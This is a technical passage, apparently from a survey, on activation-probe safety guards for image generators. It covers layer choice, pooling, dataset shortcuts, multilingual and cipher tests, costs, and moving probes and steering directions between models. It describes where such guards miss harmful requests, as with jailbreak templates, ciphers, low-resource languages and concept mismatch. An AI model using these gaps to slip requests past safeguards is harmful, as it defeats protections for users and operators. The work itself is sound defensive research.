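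Other studies find a larger benefit from size. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* that their detector improves steadily as the underlying model grows. In *SPOT* (2026), a language model scores and rewrites prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Larger language models led to fewer inappropriate pictures, with most of the gain reached by about 7 billion parameters. SPOT uses the model's judgements rather than its activations, so this is only indirect evidence that size helps probes.

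The detector's performance also depends on how the language model was trained. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their detector on published versions of OLMo2-7B from successive stages of its training. The average F1 rose from 54% after 1 billion tokens to 72% after 40 billion. It rose only 6 more points over the remaining 5 trillion or so, then another 10 after the first stage of instruction training. Instruction-tuned models also lost less accuracy than base models on unfamiliar datasets. An instruction-tuned model of 4 to 8 billion parameters that handles the users' languages is therefore a sensible starting point.

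### Choosing a layer with the U-Score

The translation test that OMNIGUARD uses to choose a layer is called the universality score, or U-Score. For N English sentences with activations e₁ to e_N, and translations with activations l₁ to l_N, it is

U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ).

The first term covers the matched pairs and the second covers the unmatched ones. For example, suppose "The dog is asleep" and "The train is late" have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) at each of two layers. If their Spanish translations have activations (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) at the first layer, both matched pairs have a cosine of 0.8 and both unmatched pairs have a cosine of 0.6, so U = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the translations have activations (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96) at the second layer, then U = 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68, so the second layer is the better choice.

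The subtraction keeps a layer from scoring well only because all its representations are similar. If every pair had a cosine of 0.99, the translations would seem to match almost perfectly, but U would be zero because the layer doesn't distinguish the dog from the train.

Verma and colleagues computed the score on 997 sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as base64 and shifted alphabets. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for natural languages. It was much lower for ciphers, which suggests that the model doesn't connect most enciphered sentences with their meaning.

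They then trained classifiers on four layers and tested them on four sets of toxic and harmless text. Average accuracy was 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. (The last layer's four scores actually average 58.1%, so the gap is slightly wider than the published averages imply.)

This is good evidence against using the last layer by default. It is weaker evidence for the U-Score, because the comparison leaves out the layers next to 57 and any layer chosen by accuracy on validation data. The U-Score is practical because it needs only translated sentences, with no safety labels. But for a service that accepts only English, it selects for a property the guard doesn't need.

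An engineer also shouldn't assume that layer 57, or the same relative depth, will work best in another model. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a detector to learn how to weight each layer, it gave more weight to the middle layers of Mistral and the final layers of OLMo2. With enough labelled data, combining layers may work better than choosing one. Jiao and colleagues found that the best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of about 79%, and that combining layers added about 8 points.

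### Pooling the tokens

OMNIGUARD averages the token vectors, while many other guards use only the last one. These guards can miss harmful requests placed inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other framing. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

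Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts. In all of them, the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens despite the framing, but the signal had faded by the last token.

Taking the highest score from any token flagged every jailbreak prompt, but also every harmless prompt from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. The maximum could still work with other probes. Doda trained the probes only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may not mean much, whereas Kramár and colleagues train their probes on all the tokens. Doda had more success with a statistical model of how activations change along a prompt, fitting one version to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. Classifying each prompt by the version that fit it better caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreak prompts and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts,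 compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probes.

Another option is a weighted average with learned weights. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, test a simple version:

sᵢ = tanh(w·hᵢ), αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ.

hᵢ is the vector of token i, w is a list of learned weights, and αᵢ is the token's share of the average. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no token can count more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as another. One alarming token among a thousand can contribute at most about 0.7% of the result, compared with 0.1% in a plain average. Full attention, which has many more learned weights, doesn't have this limit.

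Meyoyan and Del Corro trained all three kinds of pooling on one safety dataset and tested them on another. F1 was 53.3% with fixed pooling, 64.8% with the simple weights and 72.9% with full attention. On a test set from the same source as the training data, the gap between fixed pooling and full attention was only about 6 points. Learned weights therefore matter most when the guard will face unfamiliar prompts, as it will in any public service.

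### Training the classifier

Verma and colleagues took 2,800 English examples from the Aegis content-safety dataset, half of them harmful, and translated them into 52 other natural languages and the 20 ciphers. They trained the OMNIGUARD classifier, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, on 37 of the resulting 73 versions (29 natural languages and eight ciphers), for a total of 103,600 examples. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard made by fine-tuning a whole language model, used 1.91 million.

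It matters that the harmful and harmless examples come from the same dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on harmless instructions from one dataset and harmful questions from another. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from these datasets. On AdvBench, a third dataset whose prompts are all harmful, they caught only 12% to 43%, depending on the language model.

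The probes had mostly learned to recognise each collection's phrasing. In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged most of the harmless versions. Changing the layer or the kind of classifier, or using a base model, didn't solve the problem. Yet when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of these language models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The knowledge was in the models, but training on two separate sources gave the probes an easier way to tell the classes apart.

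Anyone building a guard can easily check for this shortcut by comparing the probe with a classifier trained on word counts alone. Wang and colleagues trained such a classifier, and it usually scored above 95% on the same held-out prompts. If a probe barely beats the word-count classifier, its accuracy is weak evidence that it detects harm. A better test holds out whole datasets, not just random examples.

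The labels also determine what the probe predicts. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising a harmful request from predicting how the model will respond to it. With labels for the model's responses, a probe that used only the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.983 on a Llama model. For a separate image generator, the equivalent labels would have to come from the images it produces.

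### Two simpler readouts

The Latent Prototype Moderator, which its current version calls the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, replaces the neural network with distances. Chrabąszcz and colleagues average the last-token vectors of safe training prompts to get a safe prototype, and do the same for unsafe ones. A new prompt belongs to the nearer prototype by Mahalanobis distance,

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

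where h is the prompt's vector, μ is a prototype, and the covariance matrix Σ records how widely prompts vary in each direction. Suppose the safe prototype is at (0, 0) and the unsafe one at (3, 3), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. For a prompt at (3, 1), ordinary distance gives 3.16 to the safe prototype and 2 to the unsafe one, so the prompt looks unsafe. Mahalanobis distance gives √(9/9 + 1/1) ≈ 1.41 and √(0/9 + 4/1) = 2, so it looks safe. The prompt is far from the safe prototype mainly along an axis where prompts vary widely anyway.

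Because both prototypes share the same Σ, the boundary between the classes at each layer is flat and perpendicular to the kind of direction HiddenGuard fits. The moderator turns each layer's distances into a probability of harm and learns a weight for each layer, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 over eight test sets was 77.2% with ordinary distance at the last layer, 86.3% with Mahalanobis distance and 88.3% with several layers. The average reached 90.2% on OLMo2-7B, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that generates its verdict as text. About 1,000 training examples were enough for competitive results, so an operator could fit a detector for a new policy in an afternoon.

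In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) use only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without selecting among layers. Their probe, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, takes as input the last token's activations from that layer. Its F1 was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on Aegis 2.0. The WildJailbreak score is less impressive than the dataset's name suggests, because they used only its plain prompts, not its jailbreaks. They leave other models, other layers and adversarial prompts for later work.

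| Guard | Pooling | Layers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | Mean | One, chosen by U-Score | Two hidden layers |
| SIREN | Mean | All, weighted by validation score | Small network on selected activations |
| Latent Prototype Moderator | Last token | Several, with learned weights | Distance to two prototypes |
| Khatri and colleagues | Last token | Final | Six-layer network |

SIREN on the same Llama model had F1 scores of 83.8% on BeaverTails and 82.9% on Aegis 2.0, about the same as the simpler probe. The two studies compute F1 differently, so gaps of about a point mean little. The choice of readout seems to matter less when there is plenty of training data from the same source as the test than it does on unfamiliar prompts. An engineer might reasonably begin with prototypes, which take minutes to fit, and move to something larger only if it does better on held-out datasets.

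### Checking languages and inputs outside the training data

Verma and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.4% on six multilingual benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, but a guard that flagged every prompt would average about 85%, because four of the six benchmarks consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. The share of harmful prompts can be estimated from another guard in the comparison, a classifier from the HarmBench project. It flagged almost nothing, so its accuracy on each benchmark is roughly the share of prompts that are harmless. It scored below 1% on four benchmarks, 39% on the set of Thai tweets and 50% on the Ukrainian set.

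The same calculation works for the results by type of language:

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (Defensive) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Flagging everything (estimate) | 86% | 86% | 86% |

OMNIGUARD's scores are much steadier across languages than PolyGuard's, as its layer selection was meant to ensure. But accuracy on mostly harmful prompts is close to recall and barely measures false alarms. On the two mixed benchmarks, OMNIGUARD's accuracy was 68.7% in Thai and 73.1% in Ukrainian, compared with PolyGuard's 76.1% in Ukrainian. These benchmarks contain toxic posts rather than harmful requests, so they also test generalisation more strictly. An operator would need recall and the false alarm rate for each language, measured on prompts like those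 the service receives.

The choice of harmless prompts can change the conclusion. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on English activations of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it in nine other languages. In one test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. In the other, the prompts came from XSTest, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones. For example, a harmless prompt might ask how to "kill" a Python process. The table gives the AUROC for five of the languages.

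| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Bad translations don't seem to explain the drop. Balani and Panda translated the Telugu and Vietnamese prompts back into English, and both sets matched the originals about equally well. Yet the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by 0.02 in Vietnamese. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern.

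*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that a model's activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts across 23 languages, and that the model fails because it doesn't act on the difference. Resetting the decision threshold with a few examples in each language recovers many of the lost refusals. Balani and Panda reply that the paper's harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart from harmful ones. Their own results support them for Amharic, where the AUROC is 0.56 and no threshold would work. In Hindi or Arabic, where the ranking is still good, a guard may need only a separate threshold for each language.

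Results on new formats need the same scrutiny. Verma and colleagues hid requests inside short Python programs and tested a version of OMNIGUARD trained only in English. Its accuracy started at about 50%, which is chance on a balanced test, and came close to 100% after fewer than five examples. Those examples may have taught it to tell two sources apart rather than to recognize harm, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments. OMNIGUARD also has versions for images and audio, built on other models.

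### What an extra forward pass costs

Verma and colleagues describe OMNIGUARD as about 120 times faster than the next fastest guard. It took 0.04 seconds on the AdvBench prompts, while DuoGuard, a guard with about 1 billion parameters, took 4.85 seconds. The 0.04 seconds covers only OMNIGUARD's small classifier, on the assumption that the 70-billion-parameter model is already processing the prompt. A guard for a separate image generator has to run that model itself, so DuoGuard, at about one-seventieth the size, would almost certainly be faster.

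The same condition applies to other claims of negligible overhead. Chrabąszcz and colleagues say their detector adds less than 0.001% of the computation needed to process the prompt, and Khatri and colleagues call their probe effectively free. Neither claim includes the computation needed to run the language model itself.

Meyoyan and Del Corro measured how much time and memory guards add to a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Without a guard, the chatbot took 26 milliseconds to process a prompt and produce one token. A pooling probe on the chatbot's own activations raised this to 30 milliseconds, and a probe with full attention raised it to 40. Running WildGuard before the chatbot raised it to 100 milliseconds, and running Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, raised it to 123. With either of these separate guards, peak memory rose from 6.5 gigabytes to between 21 and 23. Both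 guards generate their verdict as text, so a probe on a separate model of the same size should be somewhat faster, but it would need nearly as much memory.

For other sizes, a standard estimate is two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass. A 4-billion-parameter guard then needs 2 × 4 billion × 100 = 0.8 trillion operations to process a 100-token prompt. By the same estimate, generating one picture takes about 8,200 trillion operations if a 20-billion-parameter denoiser processes 4,096 image tokens at each of 50 steps.

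| | 4-billion-parameter guard | 70-billion-parameter guard |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for a 100-token prompt | 0.8 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Share of the computation for one picture | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Memory for the weights, at 16 bits each | 8 GB | 140 GB |

A 70-billion-parameter guard needs 17.5 times the computation of a 4-billion-parameter one, but both use a tiny fraction of what generating an image takes, so memory matters more when choosing between them. A generator like Qwen-Image, with 27 billion parameters in its encoder and denoiser, needs about 54 gigabytes for its weights. The larger guard would take up more than twice as much memory as the generator, while the smaller one would add about 15%. The smaller guard is the better choice unless the larger model does clearly better on the service's own prompts or already runs there for another purpose.

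### What the guard's model does not understand

A guard can't reliably flag a prompt whose meaning its own model doesn't represent. Verma and colleagues state this limit, and their results are consistent with it. They measured how well Llama-3.3-70B understands each language by having it classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. OMNIGUARD was generally more accurate in the languages where the model did better, but its accuracy on harmful prompts was sometimes fairly high even where the model's classifications were near chance. A guard can score this well on mostly harmful test sets by flagging text it can't interpret, but this also causes false alarms.

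A guard can miss a harmful request that its model doesn't understand. This matters less when the same model also answers the request, because a chatbot that can't decode a cipher probably can't carry out a request written in it either. A separate guard doesn't have this protection. If the generator's encoder understands Amharic and the guard's model doesn't, the generator may draw the requested image while the guard detects nothing unusual. The same can happen if the encoder recognizes the name of someone who became famous after the guard's model finished training.

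A guard can also fail when its model understands the language, as the probes of Wang and colleagues showed, so an operator needs to test the model and the classifier separately. The operator can test the model's understanding by asking it direct questions in each language. If it answers well but the probe does badly, better training data or pooling may help. If its accuracy is near chance, the operator needs a different model or a translation step before the guard.

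## Moving a detector or safety direction from one model to another

An operator may want to replace the language model behind a guard, for example because a newer one handles more languages. Keeping the old detector would avoid collecting and labeling harmful examples again, but a probe's weights fit one model's activations and rarely work on another's.

### Why a probe cannot be copied

Models differ in width, scale and basis. Width is the number of values in each activation vector, which is 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other. A difference in scale changes a probe's scores, as doubling a vector did earlier. The basis determines which direction carries which information. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect two models to share a basis.

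The example probe from earlier, with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, gave the activation (2, 1) a score of 0.73 and (0.5, 1.5) a score of 0.15. If a second model represents the same information with the two axes swapped, the activations become (1, 2) and (1.5, 0.5), and the scores become 0.18 and 0.68. The probe now flags the wrong prompt, although the second model's activations separate the two prompts just as well.

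In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The copied safety probes had an average AUROC of 49.7%, no better than chance. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares the weights of probes trained separately on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. Every pair had a cosine between −0.02 and 0.02. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the weights look unrelated. A difference in basis alone would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the models represent harm differently.

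Copying works better between versions of one model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers four model families. Probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two successors, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But their thresholds didn't carry over from one dataset to another, and on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. An operator who upgrades to a closely related model can try the old probe first, but still has to set a new threshold and measure false alarms again.

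### What convergence would have to mean

Unrelated models need some translation between their activations, and a simple translation can exist only if their activations are organised alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or training data. To compare two models, they use each one's kernel,

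K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ),

where f(x) is the model's vector for input x. Rotating all the vectors leaves the kernel unchanged, and its size depends on the number of inputs, not the model's width. Huh and colleagues then find each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many they share. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

A detector may not transfer between two models even if both place the same prompts close together, because they could arrange the groups of prompts so differently that no simple map takes one model's safety direction to the other's. The map must also work on inputs that were not used to fit it. For example, a map fitted only on harmless text must still preserve the difference between harmful and harmless text.

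*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that no one can assess a claim of convergence until its proponents specify which differences between models they will ignore. If they allow any linear map, agreement on a small sample can be trivial, because with fewer examples than dimensions, a linear map can usually match one model's vectors to another's exactly, even when the vectors are paired at random.

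Researchers disagree about how much models' representations converge beyond sharing neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with a model's width and depth even when the representations are unrelated. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled inputs, the trend toward global agreement largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the neighbour evidence too. The overlap in neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 examples to 15 million.

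Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger set, which explains at least part of that fall. They also show that the way Gröger and colleagues' correction handles the search over layers can remove the trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. High similarity can also come from architecture alone. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

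Most of this dispute is about comparisons between text models and image models. A guard's language model and a generator's text encoder both process text, which should make them easier to match. An engineer can also test a transferred detector directly, without settling the dispute.

### Earlier transfers between language models

The first transfers changed a model's behaviour instead of detecting anything. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) fitted a linear map between two models' word embeddings and used it to transfer a steering matrix, which shifts a model's choice of words, from GPT-2 Large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. Later studies transferred steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and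 3B models in the same family, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted a linear map with a constant term between the hidden states of small and large models.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied the idea to harmful tool calls. They found a direction in each of three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and moved it to a larger model in the same family, of 14 to 70 billion, using a map fitted only on harmless inputs. But each receiving model needed its own layer and steering strength. The direction went from layer 26 of 32 to layer 78 of 80 in Llama, and from layer 21 of 34 to layer 20 of 40 in Ministral, so the relative depth changed. Bonás and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using harmful scenarios, so adjusting a direction to a new model can still require harmful data even if fitting the map doesn't.

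### From a language model to an image generator

Poppi and colleagues go further by moving a safety direction from a language model to an image generator. They first take 1,000 pairs of prompts in six categories of harm. The prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. With h(x) as the average of the final layer's token vectors for prompt x, the direction in the source model is

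v_s = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(safeᵢ) − h(unsafeᵢ)].

Poppi and colleagues fit the map between the models on 80% of 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles and photo captions, after subtracting each model's average vector. The fit uses several times as many texts as the vectors have dimensions, so memorisation alone can't produce a good fit. They compare three kinds of map. The most rigid, which they compute by singular value decomposition (SVD), can only rotate or reflect the vectors, apart from adjusting for different widths. Ridge regression can also stretch some directions more than others, with a penalty on large weights. The third is a small neural network.

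The map may shrink or stretch the direction, so the next step sets its length. β is the median length of the centred harmless vectors in the target model divided by the median length in the source model. The final vector is

v_t = β‖v_s‖ · T(v_s) / ‖T(v_s)‖,

where T is the map. If the median lengths are 50 in the source model and 10 in the target, then β = 0.2. A direction of length 4 ends up with length 0.8, whatever length the map returned. Without this step, steering was weaker and less consistent.

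Finally, the system adds αv_t to every token vector from the generator's text encoder, where α controls the strength. Poppi and colleagues steer only T5-XXL, one of FLUX.1's two text encoders.

Poppi and colleagues tested the method on the 4,703 prompts of I2P. Their attack success rate is the share of prompts for which NudeNet (a nudity detector) or Q16 (which covers violence and other inappropriate content) flags the picture. On Flux1-Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, a direction transferred from Llama-3.1-8B with the SVD map lowered the rate from 0.307 to 0.038. A direction learned on the generator's own encoder, using the harmful prompts directly, lowered it to 0.085. They treat this native direction as an upper bound, but the transferred one did better. They compare the two at only one value of α, so the result doesn't show which is better overall. The native direction might do as well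 at a larger α.

### When a damaged picture counts as a safe one

An attack success rate based on image detectors can fall because the generator has stopped working properly. A detector can't flag a body it can't recognise, so anything that scrambles the picture or makes the generator ignore the prompt lowers the rate.

Two of the study's other measurements help distinguish improved safety from damage to the generated pictures. One is a control that adds a random vector instead of the safety direction. The other is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones; lower is better. Poppi and colleagues compute it on 5,000 harmless captions, so it measures how much adding a vector degrades the pictures ordinary users get. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the FID.

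| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 / 29.2 | 0.286 / 34.5 | 0.384 / 31.5 | 0.304 / 31.7 |
| Random | 0.281 / 31.8 | 0.299 / 36.6 | 0.222 / 42.1 | 0.171 / 45.8 |
| Native direction | 0.085 / 35.3 | 0.096 / 43.5 | 0.163 / 34.6 | 0.091 / 42.1 |
| From Llama, SVD map | 0.038 / 34.4 | 0.035 / 49.1 | 0.087 / 43.1 | 0.002 / 73.5 |
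| From Llama, ridge map | 0.110 / 35.5 | 0.124 / 42.4 | 0.171 / 33.9 | 0.105 / 42.2 |

On Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector cuts attack success from 0.304 to 0.171. The vector contains no information about safety, so this reduction can only come from disturbing the generator. The SVD map cuts attack success to 0.002, but it raises FID from 31.7 to 73.5, and the images match their captions less well than with the random vector. None of the controls damages the images as much, so we can't tell how much of the SVD map's reduction comes from safety information and how much from disturbing the generator. Testing a random vector strong enough to raise FID to about 73 would have helped separate the two effects.

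Comparing vectors that reduce image quality by similar amounts gives better evidence for the method. On Qwen-Image, the SVD direction and the random vector have nearly the same FID, but attack success is 0.087 with the SVD direction and 0.222 with the random vector. On Flux1-Schnell, the random vector has very little effect.

The ridge results are the most convincing. On all four generators, attack success and FID are close to those of the native direction, as one would expect if the map had found roughly the same direction without any harmful examples from the target. The paired prompts also matter. When Poppi and colleagues tried a vector made by encoding the names of the six harm categories, attack success on Qwen-Image rose slightly, to 0.407.

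The map connects the source model to the image generator's text encoder. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, that encoder is itself a language model, so the transfer is from one language model to another. With the ridge map, directions from Qwen3.5-9B worked slightly better than those from Llama or Mistral on these two generators, and worse on the two FLUX.1 models, which use T5. Related models may therefore be easier to match, although the differences are small.

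The method also works on the video generator Wan2.2, where attack success falls from about 0.75 to 0.07. But the 0.75 comes from steering the generator toward unsafe content (α = −3), so the drop overstates the benefit over the unmodified generator.

### Steering is not detection

Poppi and colleagues' method changes what the generator draws without deciding whether a request is harmful, so it never refuses a request and gives the operator no record of who asked for what. It also alters every picture, including those for harmless prompts. On Flux1-Schnell, it lowers attack success but worsens FID on harmless captions from 29.2 to 34.4. A shared-encoder classifier, by contrast, doesn't change the pictures it allows.

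A variant with a separate direction for each category of harm preserves pictures better at a given level of safety. Its best version uses the benchmark's category labels to choose the directions for each prompt. A real service has no such labels, so it would first need a guard that classifies prompts by category of harm.

As a detector, the transferred direction would score each prompt by how far it lies toward the unsafe end:

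s(x) = −(h(x) − h̄)·v_t / ‖v_t‖,

where h̄ is the encoder's average vector for harmless text. Poppi and colleagues measure only pictures, so the recall and false alarm rate of such a score are unknown. The score also ignores how widely harmless prompts vary along the direction, which HiddenGuard's discriminant analysis takes into account.

Moving a trained probe requires a different calculation. If a matrix W maps source activations to target activations, a direction v becomes Wv. A probe has to give each prompt the same score as before, so it needs a map in the opposite direction, from a target activation h_t to E·h_t + c in the source model's space. Then

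w·(E·h_t + c) + b = (Eᵀw)·h_t + (w·c + b),

and the new weights are Eᵀw. Suppose the target model doubles the first of two numbers and keeps the second. The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe weights (1, 1) become (0.5, 1). A source activation of (2, 1) has a score of 3. Its target version is (4, 1), and the correct weights again give 3, while (2, 1) would give 9. The two calculations agree only when the map is a pure rotation or reflection. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses the map in this second way, taking activations into the space of a model that already has a probe and applying the probe there.

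A transfer that works for steering may not work for reading activations. *VERS* (2026) used a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters and make them express less doubt. It also mapped the activations of two larger models back to the small one, where one component described them in words and another rebuilt them from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% for the small model's own activations. A detector needs a more accurate transfer than steering does, because it has to put each prompt on the correct side of a threshold, while a direction can steer a model if it points roughly the right way.

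### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, which every model processes. For anchors a₁ to a_k, the relative representation of an input x is

r(x) = [θ(x, a₁), …, θ(x, a_k)], where θ(x, a) = arccos(cos(x, a)),

and the cosine compares the model's activations for x and a. The result has k numbers in every model, whatever its width.

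Suppose a harmful anchor has the activation (1, 0), a harmless anchor has (0, 1), and a new prompt has (2, 1). The prompt is 27 degrees from the harmful anchor and 63 degrees from the harmless one. A second model's activations have three numbers, a different order of axes and twice the scale, so the harmful anchor is at (0, 0, 2), the harmless anchor is at (2, 0, 0), and the prompt is at (2, 0, 4). The angles are still 27 and 63 degrees, so a probe trained on the first model's angles works on the second without any change.

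Real models don't preserve angles exactly, and the experiments test whether they preserve them well enough. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. To use a probe on a new model, they only need to run the anchors through it once, without any labels from that model.

Bakker and Louizos test safety probes on six language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Each model answers the prompts, Llama Guard 3 labels the answers, and a linear probe predicts the label from the activations of the answer's tokens. The 600 training prompts also serve as the anchors. In calibrated transfer, they train a probe on each of the five other models, choose the probe that does best on the remaining four, and apply it to the new model.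 Recall below is measured at a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Probe | BeaverTails AUROC | BeaverTails recall | Toxic-chat AUROC | Toxic-chat recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 96.5% | 86.0% | 88.6% | 68.6% |
| Anchored, same model | 94.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| Anchored, average transfer | 81.1% | 55.4% | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Anchored, calibrated transfer | 86.4% | 63.5% | 83.6% | 53.0% |

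Switching to angles lowers performance only slightly on the same model, and calibrated transfer stays far above chance. But AUROC understates the loss an operator would see. On BeaverTails, the anchored probe misses 18% of unsafe answers on its own model and 36.5% after transfer, at a false alarm rate that is already high for a public service. These figures are also uncertain, because only 2% to 12% of the BeaverTails answers were unsafe, or roughly 4 to 24 in each test set of 200.

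The results do support a limited form of convergence. In a separate test, Bakker and Louizos tried to match 600 anchors between two models without knowing which anchor was which, using only the distances between anchors within each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, and did much better when the models were from the same family.

### Where anchored probes fail

Transfer was less reliable on models outside the original six. The table compares calibrated transfer with an anchored probe trained on the new model.

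| New model | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, trained on it | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.2% | 95.1% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0% | 85.6% | 72.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5% | 85.2% | 66.9% | 73.1% |

Toxic-chat is the more reliable test because these models gave very few unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts. On Gemma, the gap between the two probes shows that the transferred probe misses much of the information in the activations. Results also depended on which way the probe was moved. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 82.9%, while one moved from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B had 42.9%, which is below chance. When the dataset changed along with the model, calibrated AUROC fell to 65.1% for transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and to 79.6% for the reverse.

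Bakker and Louizos tested whether several measures of similarity between two models predict how well a probe transfers, and none did so reliably. An operator who moves a probe therefore has to test it on labelled data from the new model to spot these failures in advance. Training a new probe on that data may be better, since probes need so few labelled prompts.

The evidence for anchored probes is stronger when the same model is updated. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost between 4.8 and 8.1 points of AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 1.2. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and the anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2.

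All of these tests moved probes between language models. Bakker and Louizos leave multimodal systems to future work, so there is no measured recall for an anchored probe moved from a language model to an image generator's encoder. Their main safety probes also couldn't be used on a text encoder without changes, because they use the tokens of a written answer and a text encoder doesn't generate one. The probes in the update test use only the prompt, so they are a better starting point. An operator could train one on a language model, run the same anchor prompts through the generator's encoder, and compare the moved probe with one trained directly on that encoder.

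## Finding where the guard and the generator read a prompt differently

A guard can classify the text of a prompt correctly and still be wrong about the picture the generator makes from it. It may flag a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture, or pass one that produces a harmful picture. Both are cases of concept mismatch, and developers can't detect either by testing the guard on labelled text alone, because that test involves no pictures.

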